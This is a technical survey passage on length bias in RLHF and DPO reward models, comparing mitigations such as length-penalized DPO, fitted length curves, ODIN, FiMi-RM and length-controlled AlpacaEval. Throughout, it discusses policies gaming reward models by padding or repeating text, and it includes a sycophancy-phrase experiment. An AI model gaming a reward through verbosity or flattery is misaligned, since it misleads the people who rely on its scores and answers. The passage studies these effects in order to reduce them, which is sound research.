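DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract anything. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore added the penalty to the RLHF objective and derived a new loss from its solution. Solving the formula for $\pi^*_\lambda$ for the reward gives

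$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\lambda(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \lambda|y|$$

The term with $Z(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, as it does in ordinary DPO. The loss for one preference pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \lambda\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)$$

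The penalty has a plus sign because this loss measures how well the policy fits the labels. When the preferred answer is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the label, so the policy has less to learn from that pair, and it has more to learn when the preferred answer is shorter.

At the start of training, both logarithms are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the first update. With $\lambda=0.01$, the weight is 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the other and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues compare this weighting to a separate learning rate for each example.

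They trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the summaries. Yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many had lengths that were rare in the data. Training with a smaller $\beta$ led to longer answers, as expected from the formula for the optimum.

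With $\lambda=0.01$ on the dialogues and 0.05 on the summaries, the answers were only slightly longer than the starting model's and stayed within the range of lengths in the data. The effect was much smaller with Phi-2, another small model. Its answers averaged 252 tokens before DPO, 276 after ordinary DPO and 269 with the length term, so the penalty prevented less than a third of the growth. Its scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, were practically equal at 6.48 without the length term and 6.50 with it.

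To measure quality, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the data. With the length term, the win rate was slightly higher on the dialogues and slightly lower on the summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is a fairly good result for the penalty, since GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers.

Policies trained with a small $\beta$ and the length term wrote answers about as long as those of policies trained with $\beta=0.5$ and no length term, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries. They had also moved further from the reference policy. A large $\beta$ limits every kind of change, while a penalty on length leaves the policy free to change in other ways.

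The timing of the improvement supports this reading. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data. Its win rate stopped improving at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which also raises its win rate with the judge, and then fails to learn more complex features of the preferences.

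Park and colleagues also examined each policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. On the answers in the preference data, this reward had little or no correlation with length, or a negative correlation when the penalty was strong. On the policies' own answers, length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance, even for policies trained with the length term. They conclude that the bias appears mainly outside the training data.

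Part of this correlation is arithmetic, however. The logarithm for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, and on text that the policy wrote, each token adds a positive amount on average. Longer answers therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if training never favored length, so the percentages probably overstate the bias. Answers still grew longer, and developers who looked for a bias only in the preference answers would have found almost nothing to correct.

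The coefficient $\lambda$ stays the same throughout training, and the loss uses only the original preference pairs, so it never includes the policy's new, longer answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO computes the likelihood of an answer, so that extra length counts for less. It reports outputs 10–40% shorter with better performance.

### Estimating the bias from scores

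Instead of choosing $\lambda$ by hand, developers can try to measure how much the reward model overvalues length. Huang and colleagues assume that the score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^{\text{cal}}(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

The method estimates $b$ from the average score at each length. This requires enough responses at every length and a bias that changes only gradually with length. It also requires the calibrated reward to be independent of length, meaning that responses of any two lengths must have the same expected true quality. If longer answers in the sample are better on average, the method will treat that difference as bias and remove it.

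The fit uses locally weighted regression. To estimate the bias at 1,000 characters, the algorithm takes the one-third of responses whose lengths are closest to 1,000. It fits a straight line to their scores, giving more weight to the closest lengths, and uses the line's value at 1,000 as the estimate. The estimates at different lengths form a curve. The algorithm then repeats the fit with less weight on responses whose scores lie far from the curve, so that a few odd scores do not distort it. The corrected reward is the original score minus the curve's value at that response's length. Fitting 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor and needs no new labels.

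On RewardBench, the method raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by about 2.9 points on average, or 3.11 points when Huang and colleagues applied the fixed penalty before fitting the curve. The worst losses were about one point. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 with the method, and to 0.21 with the fixed penalty alone. That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because they fitted the curve to the same test responses they used to measure the correlation.

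RewardBench also favors this kind of correction. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time overall and about 90% of the time on its hardest chat questions, but would be right only about half the time if quality were independent of length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this. They multiplied the curve by a constant $\gamma$ before subtracting it and got the best accuracy with $\gamma=1.4$, which corrects more than the measured trend. They also point out that quality can depend on length in a particular set of prompts, such as when every prompt asks for a concise answer.

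In a more persuasive test, the researchers asked each of five chatbots to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible, then measured how much its win rate varied. On a scale where zero means no variation, the eight reward models scored between 12% and 38% with the fixed penalty and between 9% and 12% with the fitted curve.

To train policies, Huang and colleagues used five answers from the starting model to each of about 60,000 prompts. They scored all the answers, fitted the curve and subtracted it from the scores. They then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt as preference data for DPO. The table shows the length-controlled win rate and the average length in characters.

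| Starting model and reward model | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8%, 2,404 | 51.4%, 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0%, 2,438 | 50.5%, 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8%, 2,365 | 69.5%, 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2%, 2,106 | 70.5%, 1,780 |

The starting model's answers determine the curve, which then stays fixed. The curve affects training only by changing which answers count as best and worst, because DPO uses the order of two answers and not the difference in their scores. The factor $\exp(-\lambda|y|/\beta)$ therefore does not describe the effect of a correction used this way. Once the pairs exist, nothing in the loss keeps the policy's answers within the range of lengths where the curve was accurate.

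*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares this method and the penalty of 0.001 per character with its own method. Both length corrections raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of policy and reward model, but the raw win rate fell in seven of the eight cases. Some of that drop could come from a judge that favors length, and some from the corrections removing useful detail. The simple penalty had a higher length-controlled win rate than the fitted curve in all four combinations, so fitting a curve may not be worth the extra work.

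Their results on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, suggest that overcorrection is part of the explanation. The correct answer is more elaborate in style than the incorrect one in the benchmark's easy pairs and plainer in its hard pairs. The fitted curve largely replaced the FsfairX reward model's preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. It raised accuracy on hard pairs from 50% to 80% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88% to 60%, and overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

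Pooling responses to all prompts can also distort the curve, because the regression may attribute differences between prompts to length. Lamparth and colleagues later found that the correction could nearly eliminate the correlation between length and reward across the pooled responses while leaving a strong correlation among responses to the same prompt.

### Learning a curve together with the reward model

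Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build the correction into the reward model's own training. Their method, FiMi-RM, begins with an ordinary reward model trained on 30,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. A small neural network then receives only the length of each response and learns to output a number $f(|y|)$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. Finally, the two models take turns training for eight steps each. The small network keeps tracking the relation between length and score, while the reward model minimizes

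$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\rho\big(r,\,f(|y|)\big)\big|$$

averaged over the batch, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and the small network's outputs. The reward model must predict the labels while making its scores as unrelated as possible to the learned curve.

A correlation does not depend on scale, so $f$ captures the shape of the relation but not its size, and developers cannot simply subtract it. The function of length that correlates most strongly with the score is the average score at each length. FiMi-RM is therefore designed to produce much the same result as the method of Huang and colleagues, a reward whose average does not vary with length. It also relies on a similar assumption, that the right correlation between length and reward is zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open question and that people often prefer detailed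 answers.

The correction lowered the Qwen2.5-7B reward model's accuracy from 81% to 74% on pairs where the preferred answer was longer, and raised it from 57% to 66% on pairs where the rejected answer was longer. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Gemma2-9B showed the same pattern, with a larger gain, from 48% to 66%, on pairs where the rejected answer was longer.

Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers and, separately, to relabel 8,000 existing preference pairs for DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the starting model's. Each cell lists the length-controlled win rate, raw win rate and average number of tokens.

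| | Ordinary reward model | Length penalty | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of 8 | 68.3%, 73.8%, 148 | 69.2%, 74.5%, 144 | 72.6%, 76.4%, 125 |
| Gemma2-9B, best of 8 | 62.9%, 65.8%, 179 | 62.7%, 65.6%, 158 | 66.7%, 67.8%, 123 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 58.6%, 61.7%, 254 | 57.7%, 62.9%, 227 | 62.2%, 67.3%, 174 |
| Gemma2-9B, DPO | 57.4%, 59.8%, 267 | 57.8%, 60.0%, 250 | 59.5%, 61.6%, 189 |

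The raw win rates are the best evidence. They rose even though the answers became shorter, so a judge's preference for length cannot explain the improvement. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives each rate a sampling error of nearly two points. The gain from DPO on Gemma is therefore doubtful, but the larger one on Qwen is not. The comparison with the length penalty is less informative because, on Qwen, the penalty shortened the best-of-8 answers by only four tokens, and a larger $\lambda$ might have done better. Zhao and colleagues did not compare FiMi-RM with the method of Huang and colleagues.

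The learned curve rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off and in some cases fell slightly. If the bias had this shape, a linear penalty would overcorrect. For instance, if the bias grows by 0.001 per token up to 100 tokens and then stops, a penalty with $\lambda=0.001$ is correct for short answers but subtracts 0.2 points too many from an answer of 300 tokens. With $\beta=0.04$, that excess lowers the answer's odds by a factor of nearly 150.

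But the curve shows average scores, and it may level off for other reasons. The reward model may stop overvaluing length beyond 100 tokens, or the longer answers in this dataset may be worse in other ways. The dataset also has fewer answers at those lengths. According to Park and colleagues, half of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF have 57 tokens or fewer. After DPO, the policies in the table averaged between 174 and 267 tokens on AlpacaEval.

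The answers in the preference data determine the curve. It changes while the reward model trains, unlike Huang and colleagues' curve, but both curves are fixed before the reward model selects an answer or labels a pair for DPO. The policy's answers do not update either curve.

### One penalty for two prompts

The questions about Canberra and the dripping tap show how a fitted penalty can affect a policy. Suppose the reward model adds 0.2 points for 100 tokens of repetition on the Canberra question, though the repetition is worth nothing, and 0.1 points for 100 tokens of useful steps on the tap question, which is what those steps are worth.

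Developers who fit a line to score against length for each prompt find a slope of 0.002 per token for Canberra and 0.001 for the tap. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the average slope is 0.0015. The independence assumption requires treating this whole slope as bias, which gives $\lambda=0.0015$. If the developers knew the true quality of each answer, they would find an average bias of 0.001. The table shows how much the best policy with $\beta=0.04$ multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the longer answer.

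| Penalty per token | Canberra, with repetition | Tap, with useful steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 148 | 12 |
| λ = 0.001 | 12 | 1 |
| λ = 0.0015 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| λ = 0.002 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Optimizing the true reward | 1 | 12 |

With the fitted value of 0.0015, the policy still learns to repeat itself about Canberra and to leave out useful steps for the tap. Using the true average bias, $\lambda=0.001$, would not help much, since it is also wrong for both questions. Setting $\lambda=0.002$ solves the problem for Canberra but makes the good answer about the tap very unlikely.

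If nine in ten prompts are like the Canberra question, the average slope rises to 0.0019. Repetition then barely changes how likely an answer is, but including the useful steps makes it about ten times less likely. An evaluation on the same mix would mostly show an improvement.

A curve could do better than a straight line if all answers about Canberra were short and all answers about taps were long, because its slope could differ between the two ranges. Subtracting the whole trend as bias would still remove the reward for the useful steps. And once the policy pads a Canberra answer to the length of a good tap answer, the curve subtracts the same amount from both.

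*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) makes the correction depend on the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, the method adds a prompt analyzer that adjusts how the reward is weighted for each prompt. Bu and colleagues report less unnecessary verbosity and better overall responses. In the example, such a method could choose $\lambda=0.002$ for the Canberra question and zero for the tap question, if it could tell from the question alone whether a longer answer would contain useful steps or repetition.

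## Separating length from quality inside the reward model

A length penalty adjusts the reward model's score without changing the model itself. Developers can instead train the reward model so that length has less influence on the score. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else, and discards the length output before training the policy.

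### How ODIN splits the score

The final layer of an ordinary reward model turns a vector of features, $h$, into a single score. ODIN's final layer has two sets of weights, or heads, which give a quality score $r^Q=W_Qh$ and a length score $r^L=W_Lh$. Labelers only say which answer they prefer, so both heads learn from the same labels through their sum:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}} = -\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

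This loss alone does not determine how the sum splits, because any part of the score could sit in either head. But the length of every answer is known exactly, so Chen and colleagues could add a loss that steers length into one head:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{len}}(y) = \big|\rho\big(r^Q(x,y),|y|\big)\big| - \rho\big(r^L(x,y),|y|\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is a rising linear function of length. Dropping the length head then amounts to subtracting a linear length penalty from the summed score. Unlike the penalties in the previous section, this one is learned along with the model's features, so the quality head can also learn to judge content differently.

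Another loss pushes the two weight vectors toward a right angle:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{orth}} = \big|W_QW_L^\top\big|$$

Orthogonal weights do not guarantee that the two scores are uncorrelated. The covariance of the scores is $W_Q\Sigma W_L^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, which can be nonzero even when $W_QW_L^\top=0$. The covariance of the scores also depends on which answers produced the features.

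The full loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}} + c_L\,\mathcal L_{\text{len}}(y_w) + c_L\,\mathcal L_{\text{len}}(y_l) + c_O\,\mathcal L_{\text{orth}}$$

Chen and colleagues set both coefficients to 1. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy the added losses without learning anything, so they normalize the weight vectors. Reinforcement learning then uses only $r^Q$.

### What the length loss controls

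The loss pushes the Pearson correlation between the quality score and length toward zero in batches of preference data, separately for preferred and rejected answers. With 128 pairs per batch, if the true correlation were zero, the measured correlation would typically be around 0.09 above or below zero by chance, so the control is approximate even on the training data.

On held-out pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked, the correlation almost disappeared:

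| | Ordinary reward model | Length loss only | Length and orthogonality losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, preferred answer longer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, preferred answer shorter | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

With both losses, rank correlations also fell below 0.01. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that ODIN removes more than a linear penalty could, and note that accuracy fell only slightly.

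The last two rows are less encouraging because ODIN's quality score still agreed with people less than half the time when they preferred the shorter answer. The preferred answer was longer in 66% of the test pairs, so these accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model picked the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. A model that was right 69% of the time regardless of length would have picked the longer answer in only about 56%. Pairs where people preferred the longer answer may be easier to judge for other reasons, but length clearly still affected how the reward model compared two answers to the same prompt, despite the correlation of −0.03.

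The correlation between length and score can be zero even when the reward model favors the longer answer to every prompt. The loss measures this correlation separately among preferred and rejected answers, so each pair contributes one answer to each group, and the loss mostly compares answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 150 tokens with scores of 0.5 and 1, and another has answers of 150 and 250 tokens with scores of 0 and 0.5. If each answer is preferred equally often, the correlation is zero in both groups. Yet the longer answer to each prompt scores half a point more, and only score differences within a prompt affect the best policy.

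### Policies trained on the quality score

Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, a chatbot whose answers averaged 220 tokens. They trained it with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares the reward of a sampled answer with that of the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts. The win score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

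Since GPT-4 may itself favor long answers, the researchers compared policies at similar lengths. They trained many policies with different settings, plotted win score against average length, and drew the Pareto front, which connects the policies that no other policy beat on both measures. With the same algorithm, ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's at every average length from 210 tokens up.

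With 300 prompts, a single policy's win score has a sampling error of roughly five points. A front keeps the best scores, so it partly reflects luck. The baselines should have benefited more from this luck, because their fronts came from a larger search that included length penalties and reward clipping (a cap on the size of the reward). This makes ODIN's lead more convincing than a comparison of two single runs would be.

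The search also showed how much tuning can achieve without a new reward model. A larger $\beta$ limited length but lowered the win score. Reward clipping helped at some thresholds, but a tight cap kept the policy from learning. Training on samples from an older version of the policy made answers longer, although the researchers had expected it to reduce exploitation. A constant length penalty improved the trade-off between win score and length, though less than ODIN did.

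Eight college students compared responses from ODIN policies with responses from policies trained on the ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The researchers matched each pair of policies for length, at 230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax and at 230 and 240 for PPO. The students preferred ODIN in every comparison, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. Each comparison used only 60 prompts, but because the lengths were matched, a preference for longer responses can't explain the result. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 32.7% to about 34.6% with ODIN and to between 33.7% and 33.9% with the ordinary reward model. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

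Discarding the length head did not hold length constant. The 260-token ODIN policies wrote 18% more than Vicuna, and the extra length may well have improved their answers. But Chen and colleagues measured the quality score's correlation with length on preference data, not on these policies' answers. They had chosen a constant length penalty over the one from Singhal and colleagues partly because the covariance between reward and length can keep changing with the policy's answers. The same concern applies to ODIN, whose quality head stays fixed during reinforcement learning.

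### Zero correlation and curved dependence

Even if the correlation were zero on every prompt, the score could still depend on length. Suppose a reward model scores four answers that differ only in length:

| Length in tokens | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Length can completely determine a score even when the correlation between them is zero. Suppose the preference data contain equal numbers of answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, and the score falls from 50 to 100 tokens, then rises by the same amount from 100 to 150. The two changes cancel, so the Pearson and rank correlations are both exactly zero.

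If training shifts the policy's answers to 100, 150 and 200 tokens, the correlation between length and score becomes 0.96, even though the reward model has not changed. The score now rises by an average of 0.004 points per token. Training can exploit this even if the policy rarely writes long answers at the start. If 1% of the reference policy's answers have 200 tokens and the rest are spread evenly over the three shorter lengths, the best policy with $\beta=0.04$ gives the 200-token answer 96% of the time.

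If all the scores had the opposite sign, the correlation would again be zero on the preference data, but the best policy would produce responses of about 100 tokens. A correlation of zero is therefore compatible with both runaway growth and no growth. FiMi-RM, which correlates the score with a learned curve instead of length itself, could detect this pattern, but only at lengths that occur in its training data.

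### Penalizing every kind of dependence

Statistical independence is a stricter condition than zero correlation. It requires scores to have the same distribution at every length, so that knowing an answer's length does not help to predict its score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into $M$ bins by length and penalize differences between the bins:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{BT}} + c\sum_{m,m'\in[M]}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

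$\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the score and takes the largest difference, so it can detect differences in spread or shape as well as in the mean. It would penalize the curved scores in the table above if the three lengths fell into separate bins. The score can still depend on length within a bin.

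Wang and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that a score would stay the same if the answer's length changed and everything that length does not affect stayed fixed. Under their causal assumptions, every invariant score is independent of length, but they acknowledge that an independent score may not be invariant.

A reward model can satisfy the independence condition and still reward length if the longer answers in the preference data have worse content. Suppose the short answers have content worth 0.5 points, the long ones have content worth 0.4, and the reward model adds 0.1 for extra length. All the answers then score 0.5, so the scores are independent of length. But a policy can score 0.6 by padding a short answer whose content is worth 0.5. Like the fitted curves in the previous section, the penalty also removes reward that longer answers deserve.

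Wang and colleagues found a similar conflict in a sycophancy experiment. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%, then trained policies with PPO and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. An independence penalty over all answers reduced this to 62.6%, while separate penalties for preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 19.8%. Separate penalties may work better because they allow answers with the phrase to score higher on average when they are also correct more often. ODIN also computes its correlations separately for preferred and rejected answers.

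For length, they trained Llama-3 8B with PPO on preference data from AlpacaFarm, a simulated feedback framework. Both versions of the penalty achieved a better trade-off between win score and length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They also had reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt and found that a larger coefficient $c$ moved shorter answers up the ranking. This reduces a preference for long answers, but a score independent of length would favor neither long nor short ones, and a large enough $c$ could create a preference for short answers.

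*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents DIR, a method that tries to make the reward model's choice between two answers independent of an attribute of the pair, such as which answer is longer. It does this by pushing the mutual information between the choice and the attribute toward zero, a value it reaches only when the two are independent.

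Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so DIR trains a second network to predict the attribute from the reward model's features for both answers. The penalty is the average log-probability this network gives to the correct attribute, minus the average it gives to attributes taken from other pairs in the batch. The penalty is large if the features reveal which answer is longer. The reward model learns to reduce it, while the second network keeps training to detect any remaining length information. The score is computed from these features, so it cannot contain information about length if they contain none.

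In practice, this guarantee depends on how well the second network detects length information. If it misses a pattern, the penalty can be small even though the reward model still carries that information. Zero information may also be the wrong target. When the preferred answer is longer in 66% of pairs, as in ODIN's test data, a reward model that predicted every label correctly would carry about 0.075 bits of information about which answer is longer. DIR has to give up some of that accuracy to make the reward independent of length, and the penalty's weight determines how much.

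Li and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones on reward-model benchmarks and produces better policies. They criticize Wang and colleagues for forcing the scores of preferred and rejected answers together, but the formula above compares length bins instead.

### Changing the length and keeping the content

Both penalties rely on answers that happened to be long or short. A more direct approach is to rewrite an answer at a different length and see whether its score changes. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) built training data this way in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. They used GPT-4o-mini to edit the answers, whereas balancing a dataset by length only selects among existing pairs.

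The starting data was 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. Some edits changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, for instance by adding or removing filler and repetition. Other edits kept the length and changed the content, such as by omitting details or substituting different facts. Lengths were sorted into five bins, and two lengths in the same bin counted as equal. A classifier then checked the edits and rejected only about 1% of them, so either the edits were very good or the check was lenient.

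Next, the researchers looked for pairs in which length seemed to have decided the reward model's preference. If the model preferred a long answer $A$ to a shorter answer $B$, but switched to $B$ once $A$ was edited down to $B$'s length, its first choice was probably due to length. By this test, length bias affected 47% of the pairs. The researchers then paired the edited $A$ with the original $B$ as a new training example, with $B$ as the preferred answer. Other pairs taught the model to prefer an original answer to an equally long version with worse content. The training set had 412,286 pairs in total.

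A reward model assigned the new labels by judging the edited pairs, and no person checked which answer was better. Pairs of equal length can teach a model to judge content, but they don't directly penalize a length bonus it already has. In a simple reward of the form $r=q+b|y|$, where $q$ is the value of the content, the gradient of the ranking loss with respect to $b$ is proportional to the difference in length, so it is zero for these pairs. Pairs with the same content and different lengths, labeled as ties, would directly penalize the bonus, but Kim and colleagues left ties out.

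This may explain one of their results. They tested reward models on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The ordinary reward model scored the shorter answer higher in 24.9% of these pairs. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights on the edited pairs left this at 24.8%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 49.3%.

The table shows this accuracy and the results of training a policy with PPO on each reward model. Win rates are against Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, and lengths are in characters.

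| Reward model | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary | 24.9% | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| ODIN, re-implemented | 46.3% | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Edited pairs, from a base language model | 50.8% | 1,072 | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| Edited pairs, from the ordinary reward model | 49.3% | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

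The policies trained with edited pairs wrote about half as much as the starting policy and still won more often, even by the raw win rate. This strong result is hard to explain by better judgment of quality, because all of the reward models scored between 48% and 51% on the first version of RewardBench, where guessing gets about half of the pairs right. Accuracy near 50% on the Chatbot Arena pairs shows that the model no longer prefers long answers, but it doesn't show that the model recognizes the better answer.

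The ordinary reward model did not make answers longer in this experiment either, despite its strong length bias. The experiment therefore shows that edited pairs can lead to shorter answers, but not whether they keep answers from getting longer when the reward would otherwise cause it. ODIN's poor result is also hard to interpret because it comes from a re-implementation on a 3-billion-parameter model and conflicts with the original human comparisons.

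Cai and colleagues built a test set by having GPT-4o rewrite each pair of answers twice, once with the preferred answer shorter than the other and once with it longer, while keeping each answer's meaning similar. Always picking the longer answer is right exactly half the time on this set. Most of the ordinary reward models they tested scored below 60%.

### Removing a direction for verbosity

Edited answers can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. For *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues had a language model write concise correct answers to grade-school math problems, averaging 171 words, and then expand them to an average of 477. They recorded the reward model's last hidden state for every answer and subtracted the average for concise answers from the average for verbose ones. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction $p$ that represents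 verbosity. They then removed that direction from the hidden state of any new answer:

$$h' = h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

If the reward is a linear function of the hidden state with weights $w$, the corrected reward is

$$r' = r-(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

This has the same form as a length penalty. The verbosity that the model represents, $p^\top h$, replaces the token count, and $w^\top p$ replaces $\lambda$. Because $w^\top p$ comes from the reward model, if the model penalizes verbosity, the coefficient is negative and the correction adds reward.

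After the correction, the verbose and concise versions of the answers used to compute $p$ have the same average score, because the difference between their average hidden states lies entirely along $p$. The corrected score is also unaffected by this direction on other text of any length, including anything a policy writes later. But a reward model can represent length along several directions, and $p$ may represent something other than verbosity on unfamiliar text. The researchers computed a new direction from AlpacaEval prompts when they moved from math to open-ended questions.

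The correction had to address bias both for and against verbose answers. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, favored them. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalized verbosity so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. On RewardBench 2, the correction lowered DeBERTa's rank correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067. For one of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, it raised the correlation from 0.267 to 0.305. This increase is consistent with the math test, where the model had penalized verbose answers too heavily. A developer who relied on the model's positive correlation on RewardBench 2 would have corrected it in the wrong direction.

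Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers tested the corrected rewards with best-of-$n$ selection but did not train a policy on them.

### Length that the prompt calls for

Cai and colleagues object to forcibly separating quality from length, because a prompt may set a length, such as "150 words or less". Their method, response-conditioned modeling, adds length instructions to existing preference data and trains the reward model to distinguish a request for a certain length from a request for good content. They report less length bias and better compliance with length instructions in both reward models and policies trained with a version of DPO. The method does not require the score to be uncorrelated with length on any dataset. The reward model's learning about length depends on the instructions in the added data, but most prompts do not state a length.

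ALBM, the prompt-dependent method of Bu and colleagues, also covers prompts that call for a longer or shorter answer without giving a number. Earlier methods often overcorrected, so Bu and colleagues designed ALBM to first separate length from quality and then restore a length reward where the prompt calls for it. According to Li and colleagues, the separation step uses the Pearson correlation, so the quality score has the same weakness as ODIN's. The length reward is the same for detail and filler, so the quality score has to distinguish them.

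## Length-controlled win rates

Many of the results so far rely on length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval. The evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer all 805 prompts. For each prompt, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

If the judge favors longer answers, a verbose model gets a higher win rate than it deserves. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

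AlpacaEval did not originally control for length, because people had shown biases similar to the automatic judge's on the data its developers analyzed. But once it became a public leaderboard, models could gain from the judge's biases in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed.

### The regression

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, it predicts

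$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{|y_m|-|y_b|}{s_{m,b}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The model term measures general strength. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ represents how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ coefficients set how much that difficulty affects the result. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge's preference depends on length when it compares these two models.

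The length term divides the difference in length by $s_{m,b}$, the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. It then applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which turns a difference of one standard deviation into 0.76, two into 0.96 and four into 0.999, so additional length counts for less and less. The length term therefore never exceeds $\phi_{m,b}$ in size.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts:

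$$\text{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb E_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

A length-controlled win rate still behaves like a win rate. A baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 40% against a second, the second scores 60% against the first. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lack these properties.

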